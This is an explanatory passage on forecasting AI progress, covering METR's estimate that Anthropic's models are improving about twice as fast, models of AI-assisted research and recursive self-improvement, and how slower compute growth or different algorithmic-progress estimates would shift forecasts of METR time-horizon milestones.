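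The headline figure, growth of 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The earlier rate covers March 2024 to October 2025. Most of that period comes after the speed-up of 2024, so METR appears to have found a further acceleration. Infobae adds METR's caution that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. The estimate also depends on which models and methods go into it:

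| Basis of the estimate | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Lowest and highest results from alternative methods | 1.1 and 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

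Unreleased models affect the shape of the trend as well as the number. thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could support the view that scores jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise grew at the old pace. The newer internal models make that view hard to maintain, because scores kept rising quickly after the jump. An outsider with only public scores couldn't see this until those models or their successors came out.

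Anyone who adds internal models also needs to use the same kind of date for every model. If scores rise by 12 points between two models released a year apart, the rate is one point a month. Dating only the newer model by the end of its training, two months before release, shortens the gap to ten months and raises the apparent rate by a fifth.

The lower figure for all developers leaves it unclear whether AI progress sped up overall or only at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's suggestions that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others are. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with the frontier.

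Epoch AI's public scores allow an estimate of how much of the speedup could come from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. The score of Anthropic's best model rose about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus, in February 2024, and Opus 4.5, in November 2025. At 1.9 times that pace, it would rise about 12 points more in the following year than it would have at the earlier pace. Opus 4.5 was four points behind Gemini 3 Pro, so closing that gap would account for about a third of the extra gain. The estimate is only approximate because Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's.

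METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, with great uncertainty. If that is right, progress without AI's help would be running at about 1.2 times the earlier rate instead of 1.9. METR thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but do not explain why it lasted. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.) Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding could be consistent with METR's, since inputs also include staff, data and the compute used for experiments.

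Outsiders cannot check the estimate of how much AI contributed to the pace of progress. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them as a way to protect commercial secrets and avoid giving other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. The estimate of the pace itself is better supported by public evidence.

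People who have seen the internal data can also disagree. Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 risk report that its models had not reached its early-warning threshold, which 80,000 Hours describes as making two years of progress in one. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed it.

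### Whether a scaling law would have caught either change

A law based on pretraining compute would have missed the change in 2024. For example, GPT-4.5, probably among the largest models trained by the end of 2025, scored 137.2 on the ECI. OpenAI's o1, released two months earlier, scored 142.3, and their confidence intervals do not overlap, but the law would have predicted a higher score for GPT-4.5.

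A scaling-law forecast would also have missed Anthropic's acceleration, because faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Adding a constant rate of algorithmic progress would not have helped. In the earlier illustration, compute grew 4-fold a year and algorithms improved 3-fold. For capability to grow 1.9 times as fast with the same growth in compute, algorithms would have to improve 28-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is three times the old rate of algorithmic progress, an increase nobody could have estimated from the earlier data.

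A scaling law that included reinforcement-learning compute might have better predicted how long the first speed-up would last. Suppose total compute grows 4-fold a year and reinforcement learning's share rises from 1% to 10% in one year, so that reinforcement-learning compute grows 40-fold. After another tenfold rise in share, reinforcement learning uses all the compute and can then grow only 4-fold a year. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of spending. But fitting such a law requires results from large-scale reinforcement learning, and outsiders had hardly any before o1.

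To predict the acceleration at Anthropic, a forecaster would have needed a model in which AI speeds up AI research. The equation for algorithmic progress that Whitfill and colleagues used can include this effect. Let *s* be the factor by which AI's help multiplies the useful work researchers get from their experiments:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*)·(*sE*)^*λ*

A sudden rise in *s* multiplies the growth rate of algorithms by *s*^*λ*, where *λ* is again the return to experiments. Tripling that rate requires a threefold increase in *s* if *λ* is 1, and a ninefold increase if *λ* is 0.5.

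A single rise in *s* speeds up progress only for a time, because researchers then use up the easier ideas faster. For the pace to stay high, *s* has to keep growing. Suppose it grows with the algorithms themselves, as *A*^*φ*. The growth rate of algorithms then settles at

*g*_A = *λg*_E / (*β* − *λφ*)

With no help from AI, *φ* is zero and the earlier result holds. If AI's help offsets two-thirds of the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, so that *λφ* is two-thirds of *β*, algorithmic progress settles at three times its old rate. If it offsets all of it, progress keeps speeding up. A small error in *φ* can therefore change a forecast from steady growth to runaway growth.

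METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions one such model, built by a METR researcher, which estimates the time until AI can do nearly all AI research. The hardest number to estimate is *s*. Anthropic's employees reported in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. By those answers, having the agents is equivalent to multiplying the team's labour by about 1.7 or its compute by about 1.4.

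It is hard to get a better figure by timing developers at work. METR's progress report explains that many developers now run several AI agents on different tasks at once, so the time spent on each task no longer measures their output.

How much AI speeds up progress also depends on what limits research. Agents that write code and run experiments can raise *s* a lot if researchers lack time for this work, but much less if researchers have more good ideas than compute to test them. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that compute is the tighter limit. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

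Even people who took the feedback seriously underestimated it. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. A forecaster who modeled AI-assisted research in 2024 could have seen that the trend might steepen, but would probably have been wrong about when and by how much.

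A time regression would have missed both changes until they appeared in the scores, and its user would then have needed time to recognise them. If the frontier ECI score had been rising by 13 points a year and the rate doubled, the best model would be only about three points above the old trend line after three months. That gap is smaller than Epoch AI's confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro, which is seven points wide. The gap would reach seven points after about six months, and even then a forecaster could mistake it for a single unusually good model.

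## What happens to the forecasts if compute growth slows

A time regression would also not reflect a slowdown in compute growth until it had lowered the scores of new models. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tried to estimate the slowdown's effect in advance.

### Why slower compute counts twice

In Whitfill and colleagues' November 2025 model, a laboratory uses compute both to train its AI models and to run experiments that improve its algorithms. Effective compute determines the time horizon. If the laboratory's compute grows more slowly, its next AI models will be smaller than they would have been, with fewer algorithmic improvements.

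If the laboratory always divides its compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of total research compute:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

The growth rates here are logarithmic, so going from fourfold to twofold growth a year halves the rate. The paper estimates the return to training compute at 0.454, so a model with ten times the training compute and the same algorithms has 2.8 times the horizon. It also cites an estimate by Ho and Whitfill that algorithmic efficiency at OpenAI grows 0.95 times as fast as research inputs. If experiments are the only research input, ten times the compute for both training and experiments eventually gives 7.7 times the horizon.

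To make a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025, using its tax filings and data from Epoch AI. They had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how fully it used them. On these estimates, compute grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizons of OpenAI's models, so the ratio in the formula is close to 1.

One projection of future compute uses OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, which Efrati and Muppidi reported in September 2025 in *OpenAI's $350 Billion Computing Cost Problem*. It assumes that computing keeps getting cheaper at its 2018–2025 rate and that growth after 2030 continues at the rate projected for 2029–2030. On this path, compute growth stays close to its old pace until about 2028 and then slows. AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and would reach 80% reliability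 on them seven years later than the trend implies.

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. Suppose the trend reaches a milestone in *T* years, but growth drops to a fraction *f* of its old rate after *S* years. Then

delay = (*T* − *S*)·(1/*f* − 1)

If compute growth halves two years from now, a milestone forecast for three years from now will come one year late, and one forecast for seven years from now will come five years late.

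The published delays also show roughly how sharp the projected slowdown is. Horizons at 80% reliability are four to six times shorter than at 50%, so on METR's original trend they reach one month 14 to 18 months later. Because of this gap, the slowdown delays the 80% milestone by three years more than the 50% milestone, which requires *f* to be about 0.3. OpenAI's compute would then grow only about 1.4-fold a year, compared with more than threefold before. This estimate is approximate because the published delays are rounded to whole years.

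### What the Llama and Qwen test can show

The model implies that if algorithms stay the same, log horizon plotted against log training compute should form a straight line, with the same slope for every family of models. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the two families from which they estimated the return to compute. They had 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude in compute, with most of the horizons estimated from benchmark scores. They also had direct measurements of Llama on METR's own tasks, but these were made with less care than METR normally takes.

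A single slope, with a separate constant for each combination of family and benchmark, explained most of the remaining variation (*R*² = 0.906). The line flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest with relatively little for its size. Adjusting the compute figures for this, as Pimpale and colleagues did in their backtest, raised *R*² to 0.949.

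This supports only part of the model. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider evidence from two families decisive, and they note that other theories also predict a constant return to training compute. More importantly, the comparison holds algorithms fixed, so it can't show whether algorithms would improve more slowly with less compute for experiments. Without that second effect, slower compute growth would reduce forecast progress much less.

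Some flattening remained even after the adjustment. Letting the return to compute fall as models get larger raised the *R*² to 0.972 and lengthened the delays. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability then arrives seven years late instead of two. If returns diminish in this way, the main forecasts underestimate how much a compute slowdown would delay progress.

### Researchers, human and artificial

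The main model leaves out researchers, but an appendix adds them. It gives labour a weight of 0.67 in research and compute the rest, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. If compute growth halves while hiring continues, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding researchers makes little difference because their number grows slowly and because slower compute growth still directly limits the size of training runs.

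AI systems that do research could grow in number and ability much faster than human staff. If compute had been growing fourfold a year, then under the appendix's weights, total research labour would have to grow 6.7-fold a year to cancel a halving of compute growth. That would be impossible with human researchers but may be possible with AI. However, the equation assumes that plentiful labour can make up for scarce experiments, which may not be true. Whitfill and colleagues leave self-sustaining acceleration through software alone out of their model, which they describe as accurate only until such acceleration begins.

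METR's finding that progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute is evidence against strict proportionality. It doesn't refute the model, because compute for experiments could have grown faster than compute for training.

The proportionality rule also depends on constant growth in the horizon from 2019 to 2025. Two months after the paper appeared, METR's larger task suite showed much faster growth since 2024. If similar compute growth produced different horizon growth at different times, the ratio in the formula is not constant. A forecaster who uses the recent pace of about tenfold a year and halves compute growth gets 3.2-fold a year, close to METR's original trend. So even if the rule holds, a slowdown might only return progress to its earlier speed.

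### A spending plan that keeps changing

OpenAI's plans have grown substantially since Whitfill and colleagues used them. Fortune (2025) reported in September that OpenAI had raised its projected spending through 2029 by about $80 billion, to $115 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* treats these figures as cash burn, the amount by which spending exceeds income. It reports that the forecast for 2027 cash burn rose from $20 billion in early 2025 to $35 billion that autumn and $57 billion in early 2026.

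Planned spending on compute rose as well. OpenAI gave investors a figure of roughly $600 billion by 2030 in February 2026, and a July presentation put it at about $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Part of this 43% increase may come from a change of definition, because the later figure includes infrastructure. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026), also from July, gives a smaller increase.

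A higher compute total does not necessarily mean faster growth. If OpenAI bought 43% more compute every year than it had planned, the horizon would be about 43% longer in every year than it would have been. That would put it three and a half months ahead at METR's original pace, but it would not grow any faster after that. To estimate a delay, a forecaster needs the yearly figures.

The Decoder reported that, in its early 2026 plan, OpenAI expected to spend $32 billion on training in 2026, about $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. If spending grows at a constant rate after 2027, reaching that total requires growth of about 31% a year. If each dollar also buys 1.4 times as much compute every year, training compute grows 2.8-fold in 2027 and 1.8-fold a year afterwards. If the ratio in the formula is 1 and compute previously grew 3.4-fold a year, the horizon grows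 at about 85% of its old rate in 2027 and about half its old rate from 2028.

The original projection implied about 30% of the old rate, so the newer plan roughly halves the delay. One-month tasks would come about two years late instead of four at 50% reliability, and three years late instead of seven at 80%. These estimates assume that the slowdown begins at the same time in both plans and that "training" covers the same spending as research compute. The July plan could shorten the delay further, but its published totals don't show how much would be spent each year.

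OpenAI may not manage to spend this much. Its plan relies on revenue rising from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, and the company is on track to exhaust by 2028 the $122 billion it raised in March, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*. In November, Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, calculated that OpenAI's disclosed computing contracts total $614 billion by 2030, according to 杨 (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. He expected yearly spending on these contracts to peak at $184 billion in 2031. New contracts would increase spending, while delayed or cancelled data centres would reduce it.

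Construction times could also slow growth, even if money is available. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a computing project and using it. It put OpenAI's stock of compute at over $15 billion, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, the first trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035 and reduce average growth over the decade to about 1.5-fold a year. The argument applies more directly to a laboratory's total compute than to its largest training run, which can keep growing for a while if the laboratory gives it a larger share of the total.

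Longer training runs have also contributed to the growth of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the duration of frontier runs has increased 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but that runs longer than about nine months are not economically worthwhile. Frontier runs should reach that limit around 2027. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. If runs stopped getting longer, that rate would fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

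New construction shows little sign of slowing so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. By the same page's estimate, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Their compute could therefore grow faster than the world total for a time if they took a larger share. But even taking all of it would multiply their compute only three to five times, about one year of growth at the old pace.

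### Estimates of algorithmic progress

How much a slowdown matters also depends on how much progress comes from better algorithms. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had fallen about threefold a year. The 60-fold estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post that compares the estimates, gives a best guess of 10-fold.

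| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold (95% interval 2 to 37) | METR's time horizon |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using model families | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | Scores on many benchmarks |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) | All training, including after pretraining |
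| MIRI, two ways of averaging | 16-fold and 60-fold | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 |

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. For each capability level, MIRI found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to the fall in compute over time. The median slope gave a 16-fold reduction a year, and an average with subjective weights gave 60-fold. Overall, MIRI expected a 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

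Matching an existing model can take much less compute than being the first to reach its level. One way to do this is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Such gains reduce the compute needed to match the best existing model but contribute much less to building a better one. A forecaster who assumed efficiency gains of 60-fold a year at the frontier would therefore probably underestimate how much a slowdown in compute growth would hold back progress.

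Estimates also differ because researchers have to convert a gain in capability into an equivalent amount of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses

*z* = *k*·ln *C* + *b*

where *z* is capability, *C* is training compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the equivalent gain in compute is e^(Δ*b*/*k*). Suppose capability rises by 0.3 units a year at fixed compute. With *k* = 0.20, the estimate for the Llama 2 family, that equals a 4.5-fold gain in compute. With *k* = 0.12, from Llama 3.1, it equals a 12-fold gain. The less compute helps, the more of it a developer would need to match the same improvement in algorithms.

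There is also too little data. In one comparison described by Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Extending that over a year gives an efficiency gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold, which is absurd. Statistical models avoid such results by fitting all the data at once, but they also need assumptions. The 2024 study assumed that every laboratory's methods were equally good at any given date. Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate could be up to nine times slower.

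### Algorithms that need more compute

All of these estimates treat algorithmic progress as separate from compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. A modern transformer, the type of network behind current language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type it replaced. Multiplying the gains from the individual changes would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

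According to Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If this pattern continued while compute grew 4.1-fold a year, the measured advantage would rise about 1.8-fold a year even if no one invented anything new. The advantage would stop growing if compute stopped growing.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to the largest models of 2023. Two changes, the move to transformers and Chinchilla's better balance of parameters and text, accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that compute may explain most of what earlier studies attributed to the passage of time. This supports Whitfill and colleagues' result, in which slower compute growth means fewer experiments and so fewer discoveries, but the mechanism here is that developers get less benefit from discoveries they have already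 made.

But the largest transformers in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the conclusion extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude in compute. The experiments also left out improvements in training data and post-training methods. Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of recent progress, partly because capabilities improved in the year before its post without much growth in training compute. If so, progress could continue for some time after compute growth slows.

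### When the split starts to matter

The table uses the earlier illustration, in which the time horizon has grown 3.4-fold a year and compute fourfold, with the horizon now at 5 hours. Each row has a different assumption about algorithms and a return to effective compute that makes the assumption fit this history exactly. The last three columns show how long it takes to reach a one-month horizon of 167 hours.

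| Algorithmic progress | Return to effective compute | Compute keeps growing fourfold | Compute grows twofold | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year, whatever compute does | 0.49 | 2.9 years | 4.0 years | 6.5 years |
| 10-fold a year, whatever compute does | 0.33 | 2.9 years | 3.5 years | 4.6 years |
| 60-fold a year, whatever compute does | 0.22 | 2.9 years | 3.3 years | 3.8 years |
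| 3-fold a year, but in proportion to compute growth | 0.49 | 2.9 years | 5.7 years | Effectively never |

All four rows give the same forecast while compute stays on trend, but if compute growth halves, the delay ranges from five months to almost three years. The first and last rows have the same rate of algorithmic progress and return to compute, and differ only in whether algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth. That assumption affects the forecast more than the difference between 3-fold and 60-fold algorithmic progress.

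The times in the last row would not change if algorithms had been improving 10-fold or 60-fold a year, because all progress in that case depends on compute growth. "Effectively never" is a slight simplification, since a laboratory with a fixed amount of compute would still make discoveries, but each would take longer than the last.

### The case for keeping the straight line

Some forecasters would still rather extrapolate the trend. They accept that it would break if investment stopped altogether or AI greatly sped up research, but until then they expect a straight line to forecast better than a model of the inputs. Their main example is semiconductors. Someone in 1990 could have tried to improve on Moore's law by relating the number of transistors on a chip to the industry's revenue and investment. In the data offered for this argument, revenue and investment fit the transistor counts poorly.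 Cumulative investment fits much better, and the calendar year fits slightly better still.

A straight-line trend may last because many influences roughly cancel. Improvements get harder to find, for instance, but engineers can use better chips to design the next generation. A forecaster who models only one or two of these influences may bend the line in the wrong direction.

If a large fall in investment would end the trend, a moderate fall should slow it. Chips may also be a poor comparison because the compute for a single AI model, unlike cumulative chip production, is not a running total and can fall well below trend in one year.

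The chip data is weaker evidence than it appears, because the comparison covers only the years when the trend line stayed straight. It ends around 2010, when the original version of Moore's law stopped holding. The person who made the comparison expected cumulative investment to forecast better after 2010.

Still, the argument has some force over short periods, because a compute forecast passes Ashley's test only if it is more accurate than the trend in compute. In the calculation based on OpenAI's early 2026 plan, compute at the end of 2027 is below its old trend by a factor of only 1.2, and OpenAI's plans changed by more than that within five months. By the end of 2030, compute is below trend by a factor of more than 7. The old trend would give a better forecast for that year only if the plan were very wrong.

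### Models that use both date and compute

A forecaster can include both variables. *Algorithmic progress in language models* starts from the Chinchilla formula and multiplies parameters and data by factors that grow with the calendar year:

*L* = *E* + *A*/(*N*·e^(*a*(*Y* − *Y*₀)))ᵅ + *B*/(*D*·e^(*b*(*Y* − *Y*₀)))ᵝ

Here *Y* is the year of training, *Y*₀ is a reference year, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which methods improve the use of parameters and data. A model trained in 2023 therefore counts as larger than a 2020 model with the same number of parameters. The forecaster can enter any path for compute and still have methods improve over time.

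The capability equation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has central estimates of 0.168 for *k* and 0.297 for the yearly increase in *b*. If compute grows fivefold a year, capability rises by 0.57 units a year, close to the measured 0.55. If compute only doubles each year, capability rises by 0.41 units, and if compute stops growing, it still rises by 0.30. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, capability would rise by 0.24 units if compute doubled and would not rise at all if compute stopped growing.

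Neither combined model fully solves the problem, because both assume that methods improve with time regardless of how much compute developers have. Including a date in the equation lets forecasters estimate the effect of a slowdown, but the result depends on the yearly gain at fixed compute, which the historical record measures poorly. Estimates of that gain range from about 0.1 to 0.5 units.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach projects the inputs as well. *Now THIS is forecasting*, a guide to the method, explains that the method first uses the Chinchilla law to estimate an upper bound on the compute needed for AI to write scientific text that people can't tell from a human scientist's. It then combines this estimate with projections of algorithmic efficiency, spending and the price of computing. The method caps spending on a training run at a chosen share of world output, so compute growth must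 eventually slow. The version in the guide gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2033 but only 79% by 2100. This shows how a spending limit can spread the later part of a forecast over more years, but the method's dates are sensitive to values that nobody has measured, such as how much text a human judge needs to see.

The AI Futures Project's timelines model relates METR's time horizon to effective compute instead of the date, so a slowdown in investment delays later milestones. The model also includes two effects that can bring milestones forward, because each doubling of the horizon can be easier than the last and AI can speed up research. Depending on how strong a forecaster assumes these effects are, the model can give an earlier or later date than a straight-line extrapolation of the trend.

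*GATE* calculates investment within the model. Expanding compute quickly costs extra, and an optional setting lets uncertainty about the benefits of AI reduce investment. But the model assumes a planner who chooses investment to maximise the long-run value of consumption. Real investors can lose confidence all at once, and users would still have to manually enter a slowdown that began that way.
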